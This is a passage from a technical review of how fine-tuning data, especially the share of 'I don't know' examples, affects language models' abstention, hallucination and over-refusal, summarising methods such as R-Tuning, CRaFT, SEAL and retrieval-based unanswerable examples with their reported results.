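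Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in the network than abstention-promoting ones. In eight of the models, the first 60% of the layers contained an average of 2.7 commitment-promoting components for every abstention-promoting one. The other two models had no abstention-promoting components in those layers. Across all layers, the two kinds are about equally common.

The running total of the margin follows a similar pattern. On unanswerable inputs, it rises toward answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model abstains or hallucinates. It then falls sharply below zero if the model abstains. When the model hallucinates, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the depth and then falls too little to change the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as early commitment followed by insufficient correction.

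### Removing and amplifying components

Removing a component (ablation) tests whether the decision depends on it. On the held-out questions, the average results were:

| Components removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

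The average in the first row, which appears to support the idea that late components correct an early push to answer, depends on two models. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 52.9% of decisions from abstaining to answering in Llama 3.2 3B and 44.8% in Phi-4-mini. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% of decisions changed to answering and 9.5% to abstaining, so there was no overall tendency. Four of the ten models moved more often toward abstaining.

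In the second row, removing "commitment-promoting" components made the models answer more often, which is the opposite of what the label suggests. This makes more sense if these components carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable. Removing them lowered AUROC in every model, including from 0.73 to 0.40 in Qwen 3.5 4B. Removing the same number of random components lowered it by only about 0.07 on average.

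The researchers also amplified the output of each group. Tripling it had these average effects:

| Components amplified | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one error and increased the other by a similar amount, much as moving a threshold would. Strengthening the late correction is therefore not enough to make abstention more selective.

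Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 100 or 1,000 nearly eliminated over-refusal, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones by the same factors left many hallucinations in place. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention signal is inherently weaker. The cause may instead be that such strong amplification makes the output meaningless. A meaningless first token would usually count as an answer, because only 17 tokens count as abstaining. The results at moderate strengths are easier to interpret.

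A further experiment shows that the components contain information that is lost when the model adds them together. The researchers trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. On the test questions, it raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 and accuracy from 69% to 81%, and reduced over-refusal from 32% to 13%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a better threshold, but the AUROC gain cannot, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The classifier was also an average of 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the original margin on two datasets it was not trained on.

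Individual cases show how the total margin can hide a signal to abstain. Llama 3.2 3B answered a KUQ question about an unsolved problem in monitoring multiple sclerosis. One feed-forward layer contributed +8.3 to a total margin of +7.9, outweighing several components that favored abstention. In a case from Ministral 3B, the circuit's own contributions added up to −5.2, but the total margin was +1.4. Most of the push to answer came from outside the circuit, so early commitment within the circuit cannot explain every hallucination.

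### What the undefined share might change

None of these studies varies the training mixture, so any link between u and the circuits is an inference. In the Claude circuit, the default refusal resembles the base rate in Bayes' rule, and recognition of an entity resembles evidence. A higher u could strengthen the default, so the model would need stronger evidence that an entity is familiar before it answered.

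Which examples get the "I don't know" label may matter too. Kang and colleagues assigned the label at random, which may have strengthened the default refusal without connecting it to the recognition signal.

An experiment could test this by fine-tuning copies of one base model at several values of u and measuring their margins on the same questions. If u only changes the base rate, the average margin should fall as u rises while AUROC stays about the same. If AUROC also improves, the extra undefined examples have taught the network to use its internal evidence better.

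### Balance in pretraining and selective refusal

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two tasks during pretraining and later taught the model to refuse one of them. They kept the share of refusals in fine-tuning at 90% throughout.

The two tasks are to copy the first symbol of a five-symbol string and to copy the last. Each input has four solved examples followed by a new string, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. With examples such as "kqzbn:k" and "fhdsi:f", the correct output for "jaegm" is "j".

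The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on two schedules. The balanced schedule used equal numbers of copy-first and copy-last examples throughout. The imbalanced schedule began with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first, then gradually moved to equal numbers. All 100 networks on the imbalanced schedule learned to solve new examples of both tasks, but only 22 of 100 on the balanced schedule did. Many of the other 78 memorized the training data and guessed between the first and last symbols on new strings.

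Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned only the networks that had learned both tasks. They replaced the answers for one task with a refusal token and kept the other task as 10% of the examples. Networks from both the balanced and imbalanced schedules learned to refuse the chosen task. Those from the imbalanced schedule rarely refused the other task, while those from the balanced schedule often refused it early in fine-tuning and then partly or fully recovered. Both groups had the same fine-tuning mixture, so a difference in u cannot explain the difference in over-refusal.

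The cause appears to be how the networks had organized the tasks before fine-tuning. The researchers removed the input-dependent activity of the second attention layer and measured accuracy:

| Pretraining schedule | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

Both tasks depended on this layer in the balanced networks, but copy-last could work without it in the imbalanced ones. A second test gave a network examples with the wrong task's labels, then replaced one part of its internal activity with the same part from a run with the correct labels. A score of 100% means that this replacement recovered all of the lost accuracy.

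| Pretraining schedule | Restored part of the second layer | Copy-first recovery | Copy-last recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced | Feed-forward input | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Imbalanced | Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Imbalanced | Feed-forward input | 54.9% | 89.3% |

Attention keys are the signals that determine which earlier tokens a layer draws on. The balanced networks used them for both tasks, while the imbalanced networks relied mainly on the keys for copy-first and on the feed-forward layer for copy-last. This separation was only partial, since the keys could also partly support copy-last and the feed-forward layer could partly support copy-first.

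Refusal then developed in the parts of the network that already performed the tasks. In the balanced networks, transferring the attention keys from a refused input caused refusal on the other task, but transferring the feed-forward activity did not. In the imbalanced networks, the keys, the feed-forward layer and the attention values (the information that attention passes on) all contributed to refusal. Before fine-tuning, the internal states for the two tasks were almost identical in the balanced networks and nearly at right angles in the imbalanced ones. The angle between internal states may also limit how well refusal transfers between different reasons for abstaining.

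Networks trained on a constant ratio of 85 to 15 also learned both tasks and showed little over-refusal, so the gradual change in proportions was not essential, although there were only five networks per condition. The result seems to depend on the network learning one task before the other.

This result is hard to apply to abstention because the networks are tiny and could perform the task they learned to refuse, so their refusals do not reflect missing knowledge. But it suggests why the same u could produce different amounts of over-refusal in two language models. If a model already represents known and unknown entities differently, as Gemma does, fine-tuning can attach refusal to one of the two representations. Refusal training on one kind of question is likely to affect another if the model represents both in nearly the same way.

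A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues shows that the timing of examples can matter even when their overall share is the same. They trained four-layer networks on short personal profiles, some of which broke rules such as "if the name is Alice, the job must be builder". Rule-breaking profiles made up 40% of the training examples in two schedules, one that kept this proportion constant and one that raised it from 5% to 80%. After fine-tuning only on profiles that followed the rules, both groups of networks rarely broke them when generating text freely. When prompts tested the rules directly, the networks that had seen few violations early on gave less probability to rule-breaking completions. Reversing the schedule, so that most violations came first, removed the benefit.

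## Fine-tuning on questions the model may not know

The same question can be defined for one model and undefined for another, so a developer has to test the model before deciding which training examples should have "I don't know" as the target. The undefined share u therefore depends on how much the model knows and how strict the test is.

The best-known procedure is R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe its basic steps:

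1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. The developer compares each answer with a reference answer.
3. If the model was right, the reference answer remains the training target. If it was wrong, "I don't know" becomes the target.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting set.

Accounts of the third step differ. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes R-Tuning as keeping the answer and adding an expression of uncertainty.

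### How the pass mark sets the share

With one answer per question, u equals the model's error rate on the training questions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 33% of TriviaQA questions wrongly, compared with 46% for the older Llama 2 7B. If the training questions are about as hard as TriviaQA, R-Tuning would give the older model more examples of abstention from the same data.

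A single answer doesn't reliably show whether a model knows something, so some later methods sample several answers and require a minimum number to be correct. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions ten times, and the numbers of correct answers are 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Pass mark | Questions relabeled "I don't know" | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 correct | 2 | 20% |
| 7 of 10 correct | 6 | 60% |
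| 10 of 10 correct | 8 | 80% |

The developer chooses only the pass mark, which also determines u. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) calls it the "Ik threshold" and sets it to 1.0 by default, so a question counts as known only if all ten answers are correct. With a lower threshold, the model learns to answer when it is less confident. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), also uses repeated answers and, according to Zhu and colleagues, adjusts the target to the fraction that are correct.

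Very strict and very lenient pass marks both produce questionable labels. With a pass mark of 10 out of 10, a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing, so the question will probably become an "I don't know" example. With a pass mark of 1 out of 10, a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of passing.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives the distribution of scores for Llama 3.2-3B, which answered each question five times. A larger language model judged the answers. The value of u for each possible pass mark follows from this distribution:

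| Pass mark | HaluEval (general knowledge) | MedQA (medical exams) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 48% | 67% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 61% | 83% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 70% | 91% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 96% | 43% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 98% | 59% |

The method of judging answers also affects u. Counting only exact matches with the reference as correct would raise u on SciQ at the lowest pass mark from 14% to 40%. Exact matching agreed with one human annotator on 63% to 71% of answers, while the language-model judge agreed with the annotator on about 93%. Much of the increase in u would therefore come from questions the model answered correctly in different words.

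A higher pass mark raises u but also changes which questions count as undefined. If a model abstains more after training with a mark of 7 instead of 1, the change in u may not be the only cause.

### Conflicting and outdated labels

Relabeling wrong answers can make a model refuse many questions it could have answered correctly. Zhu and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

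The first is **static conflict**, where similar questions have opposite labels. For example, a model may answer "Chicago" both when asked which city has O'Hare International Airport and when asked which city has Chicago Rockford International Airport. Only the first answer matches the reference, so the first question keeps its answer and the second is labeled "I don't know", even though the model represents the two questions almost identically.

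To measure these conflicts, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of each "I don't know" question with those of all the answered questions. They counted a conflict if the highest cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) exceeded a threshold. Conflicts were common across several models and datasets, even at a threshold of 0.97.

The undefined share, u, probably determines which error these conflicts cause, because the model relies on the base rate when the evidence is neutral. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, so u was 80% and the model would tend to abstain. If u were 20%, the same conflicts would more likely lead to hallucination.

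The second cause is **dynamic conflict**, where a label becomes outdated during training. For example, a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" first answers one. The reference answer is three, so the question is labeled "I don't know". Fine-tuning may then improve the model's recall enough for it to answer correctly, but the label still trains it to abstain.

Zhu and colleagues tested for such changes by briefly fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Afterwards, the probability the model gave to the correct option had risen for 69% of the MMLU questions where it was initially below 50%. This figure overstates the number of outdated labels, because a rise from 20% to 25% counts even though the model still gives a wrong option a higher probability.

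Their remedy, **CRaFT**, selects training examples in four steps:

1. Measure how often the model is correct on each question and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it knows best, then measure correctness again.
3. Among the questions below the pass mark, discard those on which correctness did not fall, since their labels may become outdated.
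4. Keep the most certain questions above the pass mark with their answers, and relabel the least certain of the remaining questions as "I don't know".

The last step separates the two groups more clearly, but it tends to leave out questions that the model consistently gets wrong, such as those about common misconceptions. The model therefore gets little practice at abstaining when it is confidently wrong.

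The table compares CRaFT with relabeling based only on correctness. Both methods used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a u of 80%. The training questions came from MMLU and TriviaQA, so the other two tests measure transfer to new datasets.

| Test | Correct before | Correct, relabeling only | Correct, CRaFT | Wrong before | Wrong, relabeling only | Wrong, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8% | 63.9% | 53.3% | 33.1% | 21.6% | 9.6% |
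| ARC-Challenge | 80.6% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% | 45.4% | 43.5% | 33.2% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% | 17.2% | 19.0% | 59.7% | 25.6% | 27.5% |

CRaFT mostly reduced wrong answers, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-refusal. On MMLU, abstentions rose from about 15% with simple relabeling to 37% with CRaFT. CRaFT also gave fewer correct answers than simple relabeling in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tests.

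It did improve Zhu and colleagues' combined score in all eight. This score simplifies to

percentage correct − r × percentage wrong

where r is the ratio of correct to wrong answers before fine-tuning. A model that abstained at random would score zero. On MMLU, where r is about 2, the score rose from 20.4 to 34.0. On TriviaQA it rose from 18.8 to 21.5, and on Natural Questions it was close to zero with either method.

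Using certainty without checking for outdated labels raised the MMLU score to 27.2 but lowered the TriviaQA score to 12.8. Checking for outdated labels without using certainty gave 25.0 on MMLU and 20.5 on TriviaQA. Outdated labels therefore seem to matter more on open questions for this model.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicting labels with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. Its AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance, for the questions nearest this boundary, so An and colleagues kept only the 25% of questions farthest from it and used the probe's predictions to decide which of those to relabel.

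They tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with a score that combines how well the model answers known questions and how well it abstains on unknown ones. Training on the farthest quarter gave 77.6, a middle quarter 74.6 and the nearest quarter 73.2. R-Tuning scored 75.0. A simpler filter, which needs no probe and kept only questions with ten correct or ten wrong answers, provided much of the benefit, reaching 76.2.

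### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

A pass mark treats a question with one correct answer out of five the same as one with five out of five, or the same as one with none. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* instead gives each example a weight that rises with the model's knowledge. Its loss is

L = −(1/NM) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log p(token t of example i)

where N is the number of examples and M the number of target tokens in each. With five sampled answers, the weight is

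wᵢ = (5sᵢ + 1) / 6

where sᵢ is the fraction of correct answers. A question that the model always answers correctly has a weight of 1, and one that it never answers correctly has a weight of 1/6. In the second case, the target is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. The model still learns to give an answer, but adds the token as a warning.

This warning is weaker than a full abstention because the user still sees the answer. The tests measured how often the fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B flagged its wrong answers and how often it needlessly flagged correct ones:

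| Test | Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged, weighted | Correct answers flagged, R-Tuning | Correct answers flagged, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 89.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 11.4% |
| MedQA | 89.6% | 51.1% | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| SciQ | 73.7% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 3.7% |

Weighting greatly reduced needless warnings but left many more wrong answers without one. The percentage of correct answers, with or without a warning, was 0.5 to 2 points lower than with R-Tuning.

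The paper also tested equal weights, and reversed weights that emphasize questions the model does not know. The labels are identical in all three versions, but the weights change how much the flagged examples contribute to the loss. The effective undefined share in the table is an estimate of this contribution from the distribution of scores, assuming all examples are equally long.

| Training and test data | Weighting | Effective undefined share | Correct answers flagged |
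|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Favors known questions | 19% | 11.4% |
| HaluEval | Equal | 48% | 22.3% |
| HaluEval | Favors unknown questions | 65% | 25.5% |
| MedQA | Favors known questions | 41% | 21.6% |
| MedQA | Equal | 67% | 41.8% |
| MedQA | Favors unknown questions | 76% | 45.9% |
| SciQ | Favors known questions | 3% | 3.7% |
| SciQ | Equal | 14% | 8.0% |
| SciQ | Favors unknown questions | 32% | 11.1% |

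On each dataset, needless warnings increase with the effective share, as Bayes' rule predicts. Much of the apparent benefit of weighting may therefore come from a lower undefined share. However, the default weighting also led another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, to flag fewer of its wrong answers. The paper's HaluEval results imply that it flagged about 40% of them with the default weighting, 64% with equal weights and 71% with reversed weights.

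The position of the token also matters. Llama flagged 26.8% of its correct HaluEval answers when the token came before the answer, compared with 11.4% when it came after. When the token replaced the answer, 21.2% of responses were correct. With the token after the answer, 29.8% were correct, and about 26.4% of all responses were both correct and unflagged. Writing the answer first probably gives the model more information for deciding whether to flag it.

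The warnings worked poorly on SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions nobody can answer. The model flagged 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. It had been trained to flag questions whose answers it could not recall, and an unanswerable question may not resemble a question about an obscure fact.

### Giving part of the target to a rejection token

Another approach replaces the "I don't know" label with a degree of rejection at each token. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary. Their loss moves some of the target probability to this token when the model is uncertain about the correct continuation.

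Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, developed a related method for fine-tuning called selective abstention learning, or SEAL. At each step of the reference answer, SEAL gives a rejection token the target probability

α = τ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

and leaves 1 − α for the correct token. The constant τ caps the rejection target and is normally 0.5. If the correct token is already the most likely, α is zero. If it has a probability of 10% and a wrong token has 40%, then α is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The loss for that step is

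−(1 − α) log p(correct token) − α log p(rejection token)

A further term, −log(1 − p(rejection token)), applies when the model predicts the correct token. It discourages needless rejection.

This method doesn't require dividing the examples into known and unknown. The target also adjusts as the model learns, which avoids the outdated labels that CRaFT is designed to remove. But once the model memorizes an unfamiliar training answer, α falls to zero and that example no longer trains the model to reject questions.

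Huang and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia. They mainly used the rejection token to improve answers instead of to abstain. Their decoding method compares several possible continuations and penalizes those with a high rejection probability, but it never outputs the token. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning was:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL, greedy decoding | SEAL, rejection penalty |
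|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7% | 36.9% | 39.5% |
| PopQA | 32.3% | 36.3% | 39.0% |
| SimpleQA | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.5% |

A separate test suggests that the rejection token could support abstention, which these gains do not measure. On questions the model knew, the rejection probability was below 10% in 75.2% of cases. On questions it did not know, the rejection token was among the three most likely tokens in 77.8% of cases.

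Huang and colleagues allowed the model to output the token and then replaced its answer with a refusal. In this setup, SEAL answered known questions more accurately and rejected unknown ones more often than R-Tuning. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 made the model reject more unknown questions but made it somewhat worse at answering known ones. The cap τ therefore has a similar role to u, although no training example has a refusal as its target.

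*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports weaker rejection in its own SEAL experiments with Llama 3.2-3B. The model flagged 35.0% of its wrong answers on HaluEval and 12.4% on SciQ. Both rates were lower than with knowledge weighting.

### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

The methods so far mostly concern short answers, but a long response can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know* tests a method called Recall Rewrite, which checks each claim separately. A second language model breaks a training response into claims and writes five questions about each one. The model to be fine-tuned then answers every question twice.

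A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. The second language model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal. In one case, the response correctly identified a lyric as coming from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but Qwen3-4B-Base attributed it to a U2 song in all ten answers, so the second model replaced the response with a refusal.

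The method produced 302 refusals from 3,467 conversations, giving a u of 8.7%. The labels contain some errors. Nearly a fifth of the removed claims were not contradicted by any answer, and 4.8% were supported by at least six of the ten answers. One removed claim was that Warsaw became the Polish-Lithuanian capital in 1596. Nine of the model's ten answers gave the correct year, but the method removed the claim because three questions led the model to name a different city.

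One experiment varied how much of the answers' content was known. The prompts stayed the same, and every run had 1,777 answered examples and 302 refusals, so the undefined share was always 14.5%. The researchers counted refusals on two sets of 500 requests. The Biographies requests are about people with Wikipedia pages, and the WildHalu requests cover a wider range of subjects, about half of which lack such a page.

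| Known facts in the training answers | Refusals on Biographies | Supported claims in other Biographies responses | Refusals on WildHalu | Supported claims in other WildHalu responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

Refusals on Biographies fell from 43% of requests to less than 1% with no change in u. Most of the drop came as the share of known facts fell from 100% to 50%, which fits the idea that unfamiliar examples with answers teach a model to guess. When half the facts in each response are unknown, nearly every answered example already contains something unfamiliar, so removing the remaining known facts adds few examples of guessing. The average number of claims per response also fell from 16.5 to 12.6, so known content is not the only difference between the runs.

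The model trained on the full Recall Rewrite set also refused more often on UnknownBench, which includes questions with false premises (FalseQA), questions about invented concepts (NEC) and real questions with nouns replaced by invented words (RefuNQ). Recall here is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. Because the tests have equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the over-refusal rate can be calculated from precision and recall.

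| Test | Training | Precision | Recall | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Ordinary | 83.1% | 56.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| NEC | Ordinary | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 11.7% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | Ordinary | 67.7% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 24.2% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 47.3% |

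On NEC and RefuNQ, hallucination fell more than over-refusal rose. On FalseQA, over-refusal rose by 11 percentage points, while hallucination fell by only 7.5. The two training sets compared differ in both the number of refusals and the content of the answers.

### Separating the share from the labels

The comparisons differ in how well they isolate the effect of u:

| Comparison | Undefined share | Other changes | Isolates u? |
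|---|---|---|---|
| Different pass marks | Changes | Which questions count as undefined | No |
| CRaFT and simple relabeling | 80% in both | Choice of examples | No, u is constant |
| Three knowledge weightings | Effective share changes | Weights among answered examples and total weight | Partly |
| SEAL with different values of τ | No refusal labels | Target probability for rejection | No |
| Known content in *Stick to What You Know* | 14.5% in all runs | Facts and claims in the answers | No, u is constant |
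| Recall Rewrite with 100 or 302 refusals | 3.1% or 8.7% | Total number of examples | Nearly |
| An and colleagues' mixtures | Changes | Number of answered examples | Nearly |

*Stick to What You Know* reports two Recall Rewrite experiments that used the same filter and 3,165 answered examples. Increasing the refusals in training from 100 to 302 raised refusals on Biographies from 66 to 252 out of 500. On WildHalu, refusals rose from 32 to 55. The larger training set had only 6% more examples, so longer training is unlikely to explain the difference. Among the Biographies responses that weren't refusals, the share of supported claims rose from 43.9% to 56.2%.

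Another run used the same 302 refusals in training but only 1,777 answered examples, which raised u to 14.5%. The resulting model refused more often on WildHalu (97 times) but less often on Biographies (214 times). Because the smaller set also contained different answers, this result does not contradict the first comparison. It does show that u alone does not predict the number of refusals.

An and colleagues kept the total at 20,000 examples and varied the proportion with answers. Lowering this proportion, which raises u, reduced both accuracy and the fraction of questions that the model answered wrongly. The effect was large on TriviaQA and SciQ but smaller on Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Accuracy on SimpleQA has little room to fall, since the three pretrained models that Huang and colleagues tested answered only about 8% to 11% of its questions correctly.

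## Fine-tuning on questions the supplied text or tools cannot answer

When a model has to answer from a supplied text, that text determines whether a question is undefined. Suppose a customer asks about the penalty for repaying a mortgage early, and the bank's documents in the prompt do not mention one. The right response is "I don't know", and it stays right however much the model learns during training, whereas labels based on the model's memory can become outdated. Developers can also set the undefined share u directly, because they can turn almost any defined example into an undefined one by changing the text or tools in the prompt.

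The label "unanswerable" is correct only if the model is supposed to rely on the supplied text or tools alone, since a model can name the capital of France without a passage about it. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) therefore tell the model to use only the supplied context and to reply "Not Provided" if the context is insufficient.

### Making an input undefined

*MuSiQue* creates undefined examples by removing the passage that contains the answer. Another method is to use a search result that never contained it. *FinRAG-12B* takes its undefined examples from real banking conversations. Each example pairs a customer's query with passages that are on topic but lack the answer.

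Another method is to swap in a different passage. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct section of a Samsung television manual with a random one. For the question "How do I select Dynamic mode?", the replacement was about picture distortion in compressed video. Li and colleagues made subtler swaps using ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into specific ones with a passage for each. They gave each question a related passage that did not answer it. For example, one passage might describe the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887, and another its theoretical explanation in 1905.

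In function calling, a model receives a list of functions (tools) and writes a call to one of them. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) removed the correct function from the list and set the target output to an empty list. In the paper's example, the user asks for 1 + 2 and the only available function multiplies.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) replaced the right tool with one to three others on the same topic as the request. Because one of these might still do the job, they kept only the examples that the model declined before fine-tuning, and used its own reply as the target. This removes many false labels, but it also removes the cases where the model called an unsuitable tool, the mistake it most needs to unlearn.

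With any of these methods, the same question can appear twice in the training set, once with an answer and once with a refusal. The model then cannot tell from the question alone whether to answer, so it has to use the rest of the prompt. A random passage is still easy to recognize from its topic, so a model trained only on random swaps may answer when a passage is on topic but lacks the detail needed to answer correctly.

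### The two shares in SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 (2018) was an early large dataset with both answerable and unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to look like answerable ones about the same passage. About a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of those in the development set, which researchers use to compare and adjust their systems. The shares differ because the dataset's creators removed articles without unanswerable questions from the development set but kept them in the training set.

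A system that always abstains is therefore right on about half of the development questions but only a third of the training questions. The mismatch also affects the threshold for abstaining. If a model's probabilities match the training mixture, it gives a question with neutral evidence a 33% probability of being unanswerable. In the development set, such a question is equally likely to be answerable or unanswerable, so the threshold that gives the highest accuracy there is 33% rather than 50%.

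For a service where 5% of queries are undefined, the usual correction for base rates gives a threshold of about 90% on the same scale. With the threshold from the development set, the service would abstain far too often. These figures hold only if each kind of question looks the same in every set, which is doubtful here because many of the extra answerable questions come from separate articles.

### The banking sweep

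The model in *FinRAG-12B* is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Its developers trained it in two stages:

| Stage | Data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthetic questions with supporting documents | 43,581 |
| 1 | Synthetic questions about company filings | 16,773 |
| 2 | Real customer questions matched with financial web pages | 20,499 |
| 2 | Banking queries with insufficient passages, labeled "I don't know" | 17,795 |

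The developers tested ratios from 10% to 30% and judged that 22% best balanced avoiding unsupported answers with preserving recall, the fraction of answerable queries that receive an answer. Recall fell sharply above 26%. The paper gives no error rates for the individual ratios, so it is unclear how much better 22% was than 18% or 24%.

The 22% also seems to be a different fraction from u, because the 17,795 undefined examples are 22.0% of the number of other examples but only 18.0% of the whole training set. If the developers calculated every ratio this way, the sweep covered values of u from about 9% to 23%, and recall fell sharply when u rose above about 21%. All the undefined examples were in the second stage, where they made up 46% of the data.

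A separate experiment shows how much the staging mattered. The "external" and "internal" data appear to be those of the first and second stages.

| Training data | Queries refused | Refusals that were correct | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External only | 0.4% | 0% | 5.72 |
| Internal only | 17.4% | 53% | 5.62 |
| Both, mixed together | 46.5% | 39% | 3.28 |
| External, then internal | 13.2% | 56% | 5.91 |

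The mixed set had a much smaller share of undefined examples than the internal data, yet the model trained on it refused far more often. The model's answer quality also collapsed, so the run probably failed for reasons beyond the balance of refusals and answers in the training data.

The same table gives a rough lower bound on the staged model's hallucination rate. The test had 258 queries. The model trained on the mixed data refused 120 of them, about 47 correctly, so at least that many queries were undefined. The staged model refused only 34, about 19 correctly. It therefore failed to refuse at least 28 of the undefined queries, a hallucination rate of about 60% or more. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the evaluation counted only explicit refusals and might have missed hedged ones.

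If at least 47 of the 258 queries were undefined, a perfect model would refuse at least 18% of all queries. GPT-4.1 refused 20.2%, which is close to that, although some of its refusals may have been on the wrong queries. The paper describes GPT-4.1 as refusing too much, but the paper's final model refused only 12.0% and Gemma 4.3%. The F1 score combines precision and recall on answerable queries, so it does not show whether a model correctly refuses undefined ones. The model trained on external data had the highest F1 score, 0.972, and almost never refused.

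There is little evidence that 22% would suit other fields. The test queries came from three financial institutions and were mostly about common retail banking matters, and the undefined examples are private. The model also beat Gemma on FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about company filings, but the paper reports no refusal rate for that set. At a large credit union, the model resolved 84.5% of queries, up from 77.4% with the previous model. The two models differed in more than their training mixtures, so the improvement does not show that 22% was the right share.

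The order of training can also weaken abstention. When Li and colleagues trained models to judge whether a context was sufficient and then gave them ordinary training on answerable questions, the models became worse at rejecting unanswerable ones. If every question has an answer, the instruction to reply "Not Provided" never changes the target answer, so a model can learn to ignore it. To teach the model to follow all its instructions, they add some that do change the target, such as a required tense or length.

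### One hundred refusals for a television manual

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 416 questions and answers that the same model had generated from the television manual. For another version, they added copies of 100 of the questions, paired them with random passages and used Llama to generate refusals. These refusals mentioned the user's request, for instance by saying that the section had no information about selecting Dynamic mode. Undefined examples made up 100 of the 516 training examples, or 19%.

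Three annotators rated replies to 100 questions, half of them ordinary questions about the manual and half from online community forums. In a similar sample of the forum questions, the manual contained answers to only 26%.

| Rating | Without the refusals | With the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 56 | 60 |
| Correct "I don't know" | 26 | 31 |
| Mistaken "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 6 |
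| Other error | 11 | 3 |

The number of good replies rose from 82 to 91, and the model never refused by mistake. Hallucinations fell only from seven to six, so most of the improvement came from fewer errors of other kinds. A standard chi-squared test on the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Lewis and colleagues report a significant improvement only over the original Llama model, which gave 75 good replies.

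Before fine-tuning, the model already gave 24 correct refusals, so the 100 examples reinforced an existing behavior. They may also have been too easy to reduce hallucinations much, because the training refusals used random passages, while the forum questions came with the most relevant passage GPT-4o could find.

### When no tool fits

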